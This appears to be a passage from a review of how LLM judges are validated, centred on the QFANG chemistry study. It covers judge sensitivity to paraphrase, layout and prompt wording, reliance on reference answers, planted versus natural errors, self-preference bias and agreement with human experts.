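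Splitting the work into two passes did not reliably help. GPT-5.1 became much more tolerant and caught only slightly fewer errors, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter. Lu and colleagues conclude that the second pass moves mistakes from one half of the test to the other without removing them. This fits most of the judges, though GPT-5.1 and Hulu-Med-32B gained far more on one half than they lost on the other.

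The rule for combining the labels probably contributes to the judge's strictness, because wrongly labeling one difference as significant is enough to flag a report. Suppose a judge lists three differences in a harmless rewording and has a 20% chance of calling each one significant. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag the report with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Some of the tolerance figures may also be too low because of how harmless reports are counted. Lu and colleagues count a report as harmless only if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference, but their one-pass prompt tells the judge to leave the lists empty if it finds no errors. If a judge accepts "lesion" for "mass" without listing the change, its reply fits neither category. MedGemma-4B's one-pass results seem to reflect this problem. If all of its replies had fitted one category or the other,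 it would have flagged 91% of the harmless reports and only 49% of the seriously wrong ones, which would be very odd. Formatting failures are another possible cause, and the researchers suspect them in some of the two-pass results for Gemini 3 Pro and LingShu-32B.

How well a judge balances catching errors with accepting harmless rewording also depends on the reports. The researchers made a smaller test from 50 cases in Open-i, another chest X-ray collection with shorter, simpler reports. Qwen3-8B accepted 76% of the harmless changes there, compared with 8% on the larger test, and still caught every error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about all 50 cases. A judge that passes a test on simple reports may therefore fail one on harder reports.

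Training can change the balance too. Lu and colleagues trained the two smallest judges on 4,000 new pairs, half with serious errors and half with harmless changes. When judging in two passes, Qwen3-8B went from accepting 9% of harmless changes to 70.5%, but the share of errors it caught fell from 95.5% to 78.5%. MedGemma-4B, judging in one pass, improved on both, reaching 75.5% and 80%, so a judge can become more tolerant without catching fewer errors. Part of its gain may come from learning the output format. Both models' results may also be inflated, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the guidelines for the training errors after analysing the test pairs, although the researchers told it not to reuse those pairs.

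### Paraphrase, cuts and padding

Unlike the QFANG study, Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, reported how judges scored an unchanged reference as well as a reworded one.

Gulaya's study uses historical autobiographies to test whether AI can predict how a person would behave. A judge compares a model's prediction with what the author wrote and scores it from 1 to 5. To check the judges, Gulaya gave seven of them the correct passage in four forms: word for word, paraphrased, cut to its first sentence, and with generic padding added. The complete versions should all score about 5, and the cut version should score less.

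| Judge | Word for word | Paraphrased | First sentence only | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 3.80 | 5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.05 | 3.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.00 | 4.70 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.15 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 1.20 |

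Most of these judges took off few or no points for paraphrasing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored paraphrases 1.45 points below full marks, but it also scored the exact text 0.85 points below, so only 0.60 points can be due to the rewording.

Padding caused more trouble. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the complete passage 1.20 when it was padded, close to the score for a refusal, but scored the passage's first sentence alone 2.85. The rubric covered only whether the response had predicted what happened, so padding should not have lowered the score, even if a marker might reasonably dislike a rambling answer.

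The test contained no planted factual errors, so it mainly tests tolerance. A judge that always gave 5 would have failed only on the cut version. The test also used only correct text, and judges may behave differently on weaker answers. Both Gemini judges were strict about padding, but they scored the study's real predictions about a point higher than the other five judges did. Gulaya left them out of the main panel, partly for this reason.

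### Layout, length and flipped labels

Dev and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on three collections of texts. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge decides whether a response is harmful. In PERSUADE, it scores school essays from 1 to 6.

In the sensitivity test, called a label flip, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a response to reverse the correct verdict. The other tests changed only the wording, layout or length. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. For the top row, the judges saw the same text again.

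| Change | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Label flipped | 50% | 63.3% | – |
| Paraphrased | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60% |
| Blank lines added or removed | 72.5% | 61.7% | 35% |
| Extra spaces | 82.5% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Lengthened | 65% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shortened | 72.5% | – | 47.5% |

On FORTRESS, the judges did no better than guessing when the label flipped, with individual judges ranging from 30% to 70%. Flawed items may partly explain this, because language models often resist writing harmful responses on request. Gemini 3 Pro checked the rewrites, but where it returned safety errors, GPT-4o-mini checked its own rewrites instead. Human reviewers then saw no need to edit any items.

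Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording, but their figures support this only on HarmBench. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time even when the text was unchanged, so the 35–52.5% after layout changes can't be attributed to the layout. Only an exact match counted, and after a change of indentation the judges were off by 0.6 to 0.8 of a mark on average. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did far more damage than any change of layout. On HarmBench, the figures were 50–61.7% after layout changes and 68.2% for unchanged text, but even that difference is weak evidence because there were only about ten texts per test.

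The same study shows that overall accuracy can hide the balance between missed violations and false alarms. The researchers edited 16 records of AI agents so that the agent broke a rule, and another 16 so that it complied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly, but Opus missed five violations and raised one false alarm, while Gemini missed two and raised four. Gemini's mistakes are probably preferable when screening agents for dangerous behaviour, but might not be when ranking agents by how well they follow rules.

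### Rewording the judge's instructions

All these tests change the answer and keep the judge's instructions the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) instead varied the instructions, giving 25 judges the same 880 items under different wordings. For example, one prompt reads "Is this statement factually correct?" and another reads "Is the following statement accurate?" Both require a yes or no.

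A judge can also change its mind when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeated each prompt word for word. The cost of rewording is then

ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement with itself

where JSS stands for "Judge Sensitivity Score". A negative value means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time under identical instructions and 79.2% of the time under reworded ones, a ΔJSS of −0.206.

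| Task | Type of verdict | Mean ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Score from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | −0.045 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 0.02 as the smallest change that matters. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, they could show that the loss exceeded 0.02 for coherence and factual accuracy, but they couldn't show this for the other two tasks. Their 25 judges include no OpenAI models.

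Much of the instability in the coherence ratings came from the five-point scale. When the researchers grouped the ratings as high (4 or 5) or low (1 to 3), the instability fell from 0.181 to 0.074. A score out of 100, like the one in the QFANG study, gives a judge even more values to choose from, but the researchers did not test one.

Results on corrupted and benign controls therefore describe the combination of a judge and its instructions. In the FBI test, adding an axis and a rubric changed GPT-4-Turbo's results a lot, which is unsurprising because those prompts asked for different things. The *JudgeSense* results suggest that even a change meant only as rewording can alter some verdicts, especially on a scale with several points.

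A judge's consistency does not prove that it is right, as an earlier version of *JudgeSense* accidentally showed. Whenever judges had to choose between two candidates, the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" was perfectly consistent and accurate. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version. The new version presents every pair in both orders, so the same judge would be right only half the time.

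## Does the judge assess the science or compare texts?

The controls in the QFANG study can't show whether GPT-5 assessed the science or compared texts. Liu and colleagues made each control from a reference procedure, and GPT-5 saw that procedure when it graded the control. A judge could therefore pass by finding where the two texts differed and checking whether the differing words were synonyms. It would need to know that "MeOH" means methanol, but not whether the reaction would also work in ethanol.

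This is an inference from the published design, and nobody has shown that GPT-5 graded this way. Liu and colleagues don't report how GPT-5 scored procedures without the reference, or how it scored sound procedures that differ from the reference. In studies of other subjects, some judges marked down correct answers that the reference left out, while others disregarded the reference and relied on what they had learned in training.

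### Is comparing texts the judge's job?

Arguably, a judge given a reference is supposed to compare texts. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue that if "correct" in question answering means "agrees with the reference", an ideal judge should follow the reference even when it would otherwise favour a different answer. Some prompts explicitly ask for this comparison. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) criticises earlier prompts for supplying a reference with little guidance on how to use it. One of its own prompts, RefMatch, tells the judge to pick whichever of two answers is closer to the reference in meaning and style, so a judge that compares texts under this prompt is following its instructions.

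The reply works well for questions with one short answer, but less well for QFANG. GPT-5's prompt did present the reference as "the gold standard", but Liu and colleagues also say that their judge assesses whether a procedure is chemically viable, and a reaction can have several viable procedures. They illustrate this with a reaction that joins an acid to an amine. QFANG chose EDCI and HOBt and a reaction time of 16 hours when they asked for a cheap procedure, and HATU and DIPEA and two hours when they asked for the highest purity at any cost. Chemists routinely use both combinations. If the patent had used one of them, a judge that only compared texts would count the other's reagents and timing as mistakes.

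Other researchers write prompts that allow for valid answers that differ from the reference. *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, instructs its judge to treat the model solution as the reference but to give comparable points for a defensible alternative. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) uses a rubric that allows a different approach if it solves the same problem. GPT-5's instructions may have included something similar, but the published description doesn't mention it.

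### A patent that may be worse than the model's answer

The carbamate reaction, in which an alcohol reacts with an isocyanate, shows why this matters. Liu and colleagues present it as a case in which QFANG corrected a flawed patent. These are the main differences (a millimole, or mmol, is a fixed number of molecules):

| | Patent | QFANG |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.27 mmol | 0.39 mmol |
| Isocyanate | 1.36 mmol | 0.43 mmol |
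| Isocyanate molecules per alcohol molecule | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Catalyst | None | DMAP |
| Solvent | THF | DCM |
| Reaction | 1.5 hours at 0 °C, then overnight at 40 °C | 1 hour of stirring |
| Yield | 4% | Not tested |

QFANG's written reasoning specifies 1.2 molecules of isocyanate per molecule of alcohol, but the amounts in its procedure come to about 1.1. According to Liu and colleagues, the patent's large excess was harmful because leftover isocyanate reacts with water during washing, producing by-products that are hard to separate from the carbamate.

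That explanation is plausible, but they report no laboratory test of QFANG's version. The low yield may also have other causes. The patent's chemists started with only 70 milligrams of the alcohol and could have lost much of the product during purification. They may have used so much isocyanate because the alcohol was slow to react. The reaction comes from QFANG's training data, and one chosen example can't show how often the model improves on a patent.

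QFANG's version may be better, but it differs from the reference in its proportions, catalyst, solvent, temperature and timing. The rubric puts proportions in one category and solvents and reagents in another, so a judge that treated the patent as correct could take off points in both. A judge that assessed the chemistry might prefer QFANG's version. Liu and colleagues do not report a judge's score for that version.

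Neither type of control includes a sound procedure that uses another solvent or a fifth as much isocyanate, so their scores are little evidence of how GPT-5 would judge one.

### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

When a judge relies on an incomplete reference, most of its mistakes are too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on short factual answers with those of human annotators. One judge marked 624 answers right or wrong against a list of references. It was too strict on 66 answers and too lenient on 5. Most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete. One incomplete reference in the study gave only where a river ends, although the question also asked where it begins.

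A judge can be too strict only on a correct answer, so a collection with many correct answers would produce more overly strict scores anyway. A later sample showed that this isn't the whole explanation. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 new answers and could classify 384 as correct or incorrect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same type of judge scored the correct answers an average of 0.198 too low and the incorrect ones an average of only 0.027 too high. The researchers had deliberately drawn many answers that the dataset labelled wrong, so the judge might be less strict in ordinary use.

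The most direct evidence comes from 26 answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but the annotators found correct. Judges given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges also given facts retrieved from other sources gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the judges could recognise many of these answers as correct given the right information.

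Telling the judge to accept alternatives may not be enough. One of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested had instructions to accept "true alternative answers", yet it still took an average of 0.161 off correct answers. Its prompt also limited it to the evidence supplied, which was the reference list. A judge that kept to this list would often be unable to tell whether an answer missing from it was true. The *BenGER* prompt has a similar tension, because it allows defensible alternatives but limits the judge to the facts of the case, the student's answer and the model solution.

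References are still useful. Feng and colleagues built their own grader, which consults Wikipedia when an answer doesn't match the reference list. It did better overall, but the simple reference-based judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset labelled correct. They conclude that matching answers to references is hard to improve on when the references are complete and current.

It is hard to know whether a reference is complete. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, reports that some of its answer lists lacked valid synonyms. The omissions were noticed because many models kept giving the same unlisted word. This method would miss a correct answer that only one model gives.

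Longer answers raise the same problem. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers to real questions about Korean fire-safety law, using the National Fire Agency's replies as references. GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers. Of all the answers, 10.8% were rejected by GPT-4o but accepted by the raters, and 0.9% were accepted by GPT-4o but rejected by the raters. GPT-4o thus rejected 15% of the answers the raters considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong.

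Chae and colleagues say most wrongful rejections occurred when the official reply was brief and the model's answer was more specific. In their example, someone asks whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can go without fire detectors. The official reply says an exemption for places open to outside air may apply, and advises asking the local fire station. The model listed that exemption and seven others. The raters accepted this answer, but GPT-4o rejected it.

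GPT-4o may have rejected the answer for some reason other than its extra detail. It could reply only with a 1 or a 0, so it gave no explanation. Several of the other exemptions, such as those for bathrooms and foundries, have little to do with ramps, and the answer omitted the advice to ask the fire station. A strict human marker might have rejected it too. Elsewhere, Chae and colleagues give a conflicting account, describing the wrongly rejected answers as not specific enough. Their figures are good evidence that this judge was too strict, but weaker evidence of why.

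### When the judge disregards the reference

Lee and colleagues tested for the opposite failure by giving judges false references. They took questions from four datasets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people and things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). The first three supplied about 1,000 questions each and FreshQA about 450. The test worked like this:

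1. The researchers replaced each reference answer with a false one. In a "random swap", this was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name for another's. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.
2. GPT-4o wrote two sentence-length answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the false reference.
3. Each judge graded both answers against the original reference and then against the false one.

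A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever answer matches the reference in front of it and reject the other. Its accuracy is

accuracy = (share of matching answers accepted + share of non-matching answers rejected) / 2

The table below shows how many percentage points six of the thirteen judges lost after a random swap. All six scored above 92% with the original references.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
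|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning version) | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Plausible swaps did less damage, and the largest drop was 22 points. This may be because random swaps can be absurd. One gave "Bing Russell", an American actor, as the reference answer to a question asking for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

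The judges with large drops failed in different ways. After random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched the false reference, but it also rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which did not match. It seems to have required answers to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which almost none could do because the reference was false. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to replacing the reference with its own knowledge, accepting 58% of the true answers even though the reference contradicted them.

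Several results support the explanation that the judges' own knowledge interfered with their grading. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference was a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, so the judges could follow the instructions when they had no reason to disagree with the reference. The drop was also larger when the false reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

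Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped only in part, reducing its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap, and in all of them GPT-4o's reasoning had appealed to world knowledge.

Whether a judge fails when it disregards the reference depends on what the judge is for. A human marker who saw "Bing Russell" on the answer sheet would suspect a misprint and might sensibly ignore it. Lee and colleagues accept that their references can look implausible but maintain that the judge's task is to follow them. In chemistry, where the reference might be a patent procedure with a 4% yield, a judge that questions the reference could be more useful than one that always follows it.

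### How far does GPT-5 follow the reference?

GPT-5, the judge in the QFANG study, followed the reference more closely than any other model in the table. After random swaps of the SciQ references, it accepted 98.8% of the false answers that matched the reference and rejected 91.8% of the true ones. Its own answers had agreed with the original references on 900 of the 1,000 questions, so these errors were not simply due to ignorance of the facts. Together, these figures mean that GPT-5 rejected an answer it would have given itself on roughly four in five questions or more.

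This is what Lee and colleagues wanted from a judge. It also shows that GPT-5 can follow a reference over facts it learned in training, which makes it more plausible that GPT-5 did so when grading chemistry. The evidence is indirect, because the answers here were one sentence long and GPT-5 had to judge only whether they were correct. The QFANG rubric also covered matters such as toxic substances, which a judge can assess without the reference.

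Newer judges also follow false references when grading physics. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The judges marked the answers without a solution to refer to, with the official solution and with a false one. Their marks moved closer to those of three human markers when they had the official solution and further away when they had the false one.

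But false solutions did not disrupt the judges' ranking of the answers. If the judges had only checked for agreement with the false solution, they should often have stopped ranking better answers higher. So these judges probably combined the reference with their own assessment of the physics. The result could also depend on how much correct working the false solutions kept. GPT-3.5, not students, wrote the answers, and most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so judges might weigh the reference against their own assessment differently when grading a long chemical procedure.

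### Why both kinds of judge pass the controls

In the QFANG controls, the reference and the chemistry point to the same verdict, provided that the patent procedure works. A judge can therefore pass by relying on either. They come apart only for procedures that the controls do not include:

| Procedure | Matches the reference? | Would it work? | Score if the judge relies on the reference | Score if the judge relies on its own chemistry |
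|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign control | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Corrupted control | No | No | Low | Low |
| Sound alternative | No | Yes | Low | High |
| Copy of a faulty patent | Yes | No | High | Low |

A judge that behaved as GPT-4o did with the false references, and demanded agreement with both, would also pass, because it would give a high score to the benign control and a low score to everything else in the table.

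A pass is therefore most informative about procedures that stay close to the reference, where a difference is usually either a synonym or a mistake. It is less informative about a model that tends to choose other solvents or reagents. QFANG was trained on patent procedures, so it is more likely than GPT-5 to make the choices found in patents. If the judge relied mainly on the reference, some of QFANG's 10.4-point lead over GPT-5 could reflect those habits rather than better chemistry. The controls also can't show how many of the points QFANG lost were for errors and how many were for sound choices that differed from the patent's.

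## What does passing the controls leave unproved?

A judge that passes both kinds of control may still miss the errors that models naturally make, rank two good models in the wrong order, or disagree with experts about individual answers. The controls in the QFANG study didn't directly test for any of these problems. Researchers in other fields have tested for them, and their results give some idea of how much passing the controls proves.

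### From planted errors to the errors models make

Liu and colleagues planted reagents that made no chemical sense, a cruder mistake than models usually make. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes models make when they write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals. Some instructions left out necessary steps or gave no times, quantities or temperatures. Others gave wrong values, called for something unsafe or contradicted themselves. One model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned flat but left out the 30 days that the seller must give the other owners to respond. Its instructions read well, so a judge would have to notice the omission to catch the mistake.

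It is still reasonable to expect some of the skill at catching obvious errors to carry over to subtler ones. Noticing that table salt can't make a carbamate takes some knowledge of the reaction, and that knowledge would also help a judge catch a less obvious mistake. A few researchers have checked this by testing the same models on both kinds of error.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison between planted bugs and natural ones, which a language model wrote without being asked to. Twelve language models read a specification and one module of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and decided whether the module was correct. Each of 42 designs had a correct module, one with a natural bug, and one with a planted bug, such as a flipped comparison. Over 504 verdicts on each kind of bug, the models missed the natural bugs 28 times and the planted ones 9 times.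 Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to catch because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

The models were therefore three times as likely to miss natural bugs, but they still caught 94% of them. The 504 verdicts cover only 42 natural bugs, so a few hard ones could account for much of the difference. Still, ten of the twelve models did worse on the natural bugs.

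In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on biology protocols. Their system, also called LabCompiler, repairs faulty protocols before people or machines carry them out. They planted one error in each of 2,000 sound protocols, for example by changing an incubation temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C. They also collected 259 protocols containing errors made by teams preparing for iGEM, a student synthetic biology competition. Each system had to name the type of error and correct it, and two other language models scored the corrections out of 100.

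| System | Type named, planted | Type named, natural | Repair score, planted | Repair score, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8% | 43.6% | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9% | 54.4% | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6% | 76.8% | 54.0 | 55.5 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the basic LabCompiler, which runs on it, both had more trouble naming natural errors than planted ones, but repaired the two kinds about equally well. The natural errors may therefore have been harder to categorise without being harder to fix. People made these natural errors, and a language model's errors might differ.

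The type of error affected Claude Opus 5's accuracy more than whether the error was planted or natural. Among planted errors, it named the type correctly for 79% of the replaced reagents and parameters, but for only 47% of the instructions that Li and colleagues had made vague, such as "add an appropriate amount of buffer". That 32-point gap is larger than the 7-to-12-point drop between planted and natural errors in the first two rows of the table. The wrong reagents in the QFANG study belong to the easier type.

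The largest drop comes from AI systems that review scientific papers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences. Their own reviewing system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, and generally caught fewer the further they were from those claims. When run on papers that had been withdrawn because of real errors, the system found the error the authors had cited in 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar concerns.

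Much of that drop may have other causes. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and Teo and colleagues had designed their system for machine learning. Some of the authors' explanations were also too vague to match. One mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. The system had questioned the proof of that lemma, but this counted as a miss under the strict rule.

Planted errors can also mislead researchers about which mistakes a judge makes. Bologna and colleagues planted one to three errors in each of a set of radiology reports, and the judges undercounted omissions. In another set, where experts had counted the significant errors, most judges counted too many when the experts had found fewer than six. A researcher who had seen only the planted omissions would have expected the opposite. However, the two sets came from different collections, and the experts may have excused differences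 that the judges counted.

### Why planted errors may be easier, and when they are good enough

An inserted error can leave traces in the wording. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions in the study by Teo and colleagues and judged that 34% did not flow from the surrounding sentences. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested programs that try to detect false statements, some of them by using a model's internal activity. On collections in which the false answers differed in wording from the true ones, programs that exploited the difference scored between 0.85 and 1.00, where guessing scores 0.5. Without those differences, they did little better than guessing. Such traces are a smaller concern for the QFANG controls, because GPT-5 had the reference procedure and could find every changed word without them.

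Other results suggest that planted errors can be a good substitute for natural ones. The "memory" in the table above is a set of notes that LabCompiler made from 400 planted errors and their corrections. With these notes, it named the type of 76.8% of the natural errors, up from 54.4% without them. This was a larger gain than it made on planted errors. The planted errors must have had a lot in common with the students' mistakes for this to work.

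*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a similar success in peer reviews. A model trained only on planted false claims caught all 20 real ones that annotators had found in 1,161 reviews. But its false-positive rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if the rate is per review. With only 20 real cases, the true detection rate could also be as low as about 83%.

Planted errors may be most dependable for comparing several metrics. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), a language model damaged good answers by controlled amounts. The researchers measured how well each metric tracked the amount of damage, then compared this with how well it tracked human ratings. For question answering, the correlation between these two measures was above 0.9. It was lower in Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa, where the model may have damaged the texts less consistently.

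Planted errors that resemble a model's real ones may still be a poor substitute for them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program to imitate the mistakes that models make in step-by-step reasoning. In 10,000 samples for each point where a model had gone wrong, the program reproduced nearly all of the models' own errors. Training on the planted errors still did not teach the models to correct themselves. Training a model is different from testing a judge, but the result is a reason not to assume that similar errors are interchangeable.

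Researchers can also collect errors by setting up conditions in which a model is likely to make them. In *Mycelium*, a survey of tests for false statements, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat these as a category between natural and synthetic errors. They argue that a score reflects both the detector and the test used. By that standard, the QFANG scores measure how well GPT-5 catches nonsensical reagents and swapped steps. GPT-5 would probably catch fewer of the mistakes that models make in chemistry, but none of these studies shows how many fewer.

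### From large gaps to small ones

In the QFANG study, one planted error lowered the score by about 51 points, while the best QFANG model led GPT-5, the strongest outside model, by only 10.4 points. The controls show that the judge can distinguish gross errors from correct text. Whether they also support the model ranking depends on the kinds of errors the models made.

If every procedure a model wrote were either as good as the benign control or as bad as one with a single planted error, QFANG's average of 78.2 would mean that about 76% of its procedures were sound, and GPT-5's average of 67.8 would mean about 56%. A judge that reliably distinguished sound procedures from flawed ones would then rank the models correctly, given enough procedures.

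Each of the models' procedures may instead contain several small faults, such as too short a reaction time or a missing wash. The 10.4 points would then depend on how many marks the judge takes off for each fault, which none of the controls tested.

Grading more procedures reduces the effect of the judge's random mistakes, but not of a consistent preference, such as favoring the reagents in the patent. QFANG also scores higher on word-overlap metrics, with a BLEU-4 score of 61.3 against 54.4 for GPT-5, but these scores also rise with similarity to the patent, so they can't rule out such a preference.

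Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-Synth*, provide a direct test of how judges rank close competitors. They had four language models read materials science papers and turn the descriptions of how each material was made into structured records. Experts scored the records from 1 to 5, and the same four models scored them as judges. These are the rankings:

| Who scored | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
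|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Claude | Gemini | Qwen | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini |

The experts gave Claude an average score of 3.67 and Qwen 3.25. The difference is about a tenth of the range of the 1-to-5 scale, comparable to QFANG's lead, and every judge ranked these two in the right order. But three of the four judges ranked Gemini last, although the experts had placed it between Claude and Qwen. A lead of this size therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge has ranked two models correctly, even when it picks the right winner. The sample was small, and a few records could have changed the order of the lower-ranked models.

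Chang and colleagues used four judges, including one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to grade how-to instructions written by those companies' models. All four judges ranked the models in the same order. This makes it unlikely that the ranking was due to one judge's bias, but the judges could still share a bias that people don't have.

### Does GPT-5 favour its own procedures?

GPT-5 graded its own procedures in the QFANG study. Some judges give higher scores to text from their own model family, a bias known as self-preference. This bias would have raised GPT-5's score and made QFANG's lead look smaller than it was, so it doesn't undermine the claim that QFANG was better.

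The clearest recent case of a judge favouring its own output is Gemini 3 Flash in the study by Lederbauer and colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave its own records an average of 4.80 and the other models' records 3.52. The experts also thought Gemini's records were better than average, and allowing for this reduced the unexplained advantage from 1.28 points to 0.44, or 11% of the scale's range. If GPT-5 had favoured its own output by the same proportion, 11 points out of 100, QFANG's real lead would be about twice the published one.

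The figures for Gemini are hard to reconcile with the ranking table, where its own scores put its records third. The two calculations may cover different sets of records. The other judges showed no such bias. Claude and Qwen scored their own records about the same as other models', and DeepSeek scored its own 0.67 points lower. A judge that scored its own records unfairly low would be a bigger problem for the QFANG result, but the experts also ranked DeepSeek's records last, so its low scores may have been fair.

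Two other studies looked for self-preference and found almost none. In *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models try to prove false theorems, replacing the judge, GPT-5-mini, with Grok-4-fast left the models' scores almost unchanged. *EngTrace* (2025) used a panel of three judges to check engineering solutions. Leaving out the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006, no more than leaving out one of the other judges.

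A judge can be impartial but inaccurate, however, if it accepts most mistakes from nearly every model. The *EngTrace* judges each accepted 90–97% of the incorrect steps for all but one of the models they graded. In a separate test with planted conceptual errors, four judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

None of these studies tested GPT-5 on chemical procedures, and self-preference seems to vary between judges, so the studies can't show whether it affected the QFANG scores. Liu and colleagues did not publish scores from a second judge for the same comparison.

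### From passing the controls to agreeing with experts

Any chemist would agree that table salt can't replace an isocyanate and that "MeOH" means methanol. Passing the controls therefore shows that a judge agrees with experts on extreme cases, but not how well it agrees with them on the answers in between. Three studies of procedures compared judges with people on ordinary answers.

Chang and colleagues had LLM judges and human annotators decide whether a set of how-to instructions contained a *critical failure*, meaning a fault that would prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. Both saw the goal, a reference procedure and the model's version. Three annotators labelled 200 examples, and the majority vote set each example's label.

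Five LLM judges agreed with the majority on 76.5–83.0% of the examples. When Chang and colleagues compared each annotator with the others, agreement was 84.7–88.5%. GPT-5 was the best judge, and its results are the closest evidence on how the QFANG judge handles natural errors in procedures. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 caught 82 of the 98 critical failures and accepted 84 of the 102 procedures that had none.

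If GPT-5 made mistakes at these rates for every model it graded, a true difference of 15 points between two models' success rates would appear as about 10 points, and the better model would still score higher. The order could change only if GPT-5 made mistakes at different rates for different models.

It is unclear how far this applies to chemistry. The annotators were not specialists, and Chang and colleagues left out procedures that required specialised knowledge. Even with everyday procedures, the annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.593, and it was 0.307 when they had to agree on where the first failure occurred.

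Lederbauer and colleagues had experts score 80 procedures from 36 papers. The question was whether a record matched the paper, not whether the procedure would work. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which can be written as

ICC = V_records / (V_records + V_strictness + V_other)

V_records is the variation in scores due to differences between records, V_strictness is the variation due to one grader being stricter overall, and V_other is the remaining variation. Identical scores give an ICC of 1, and unrelated scores give about 0. The figures below exclude each judge's scores for its own records.

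| Judge | Average score compared with the experts' | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.30 lower | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.45 lower | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.13 lower | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 higher | 0.07 |

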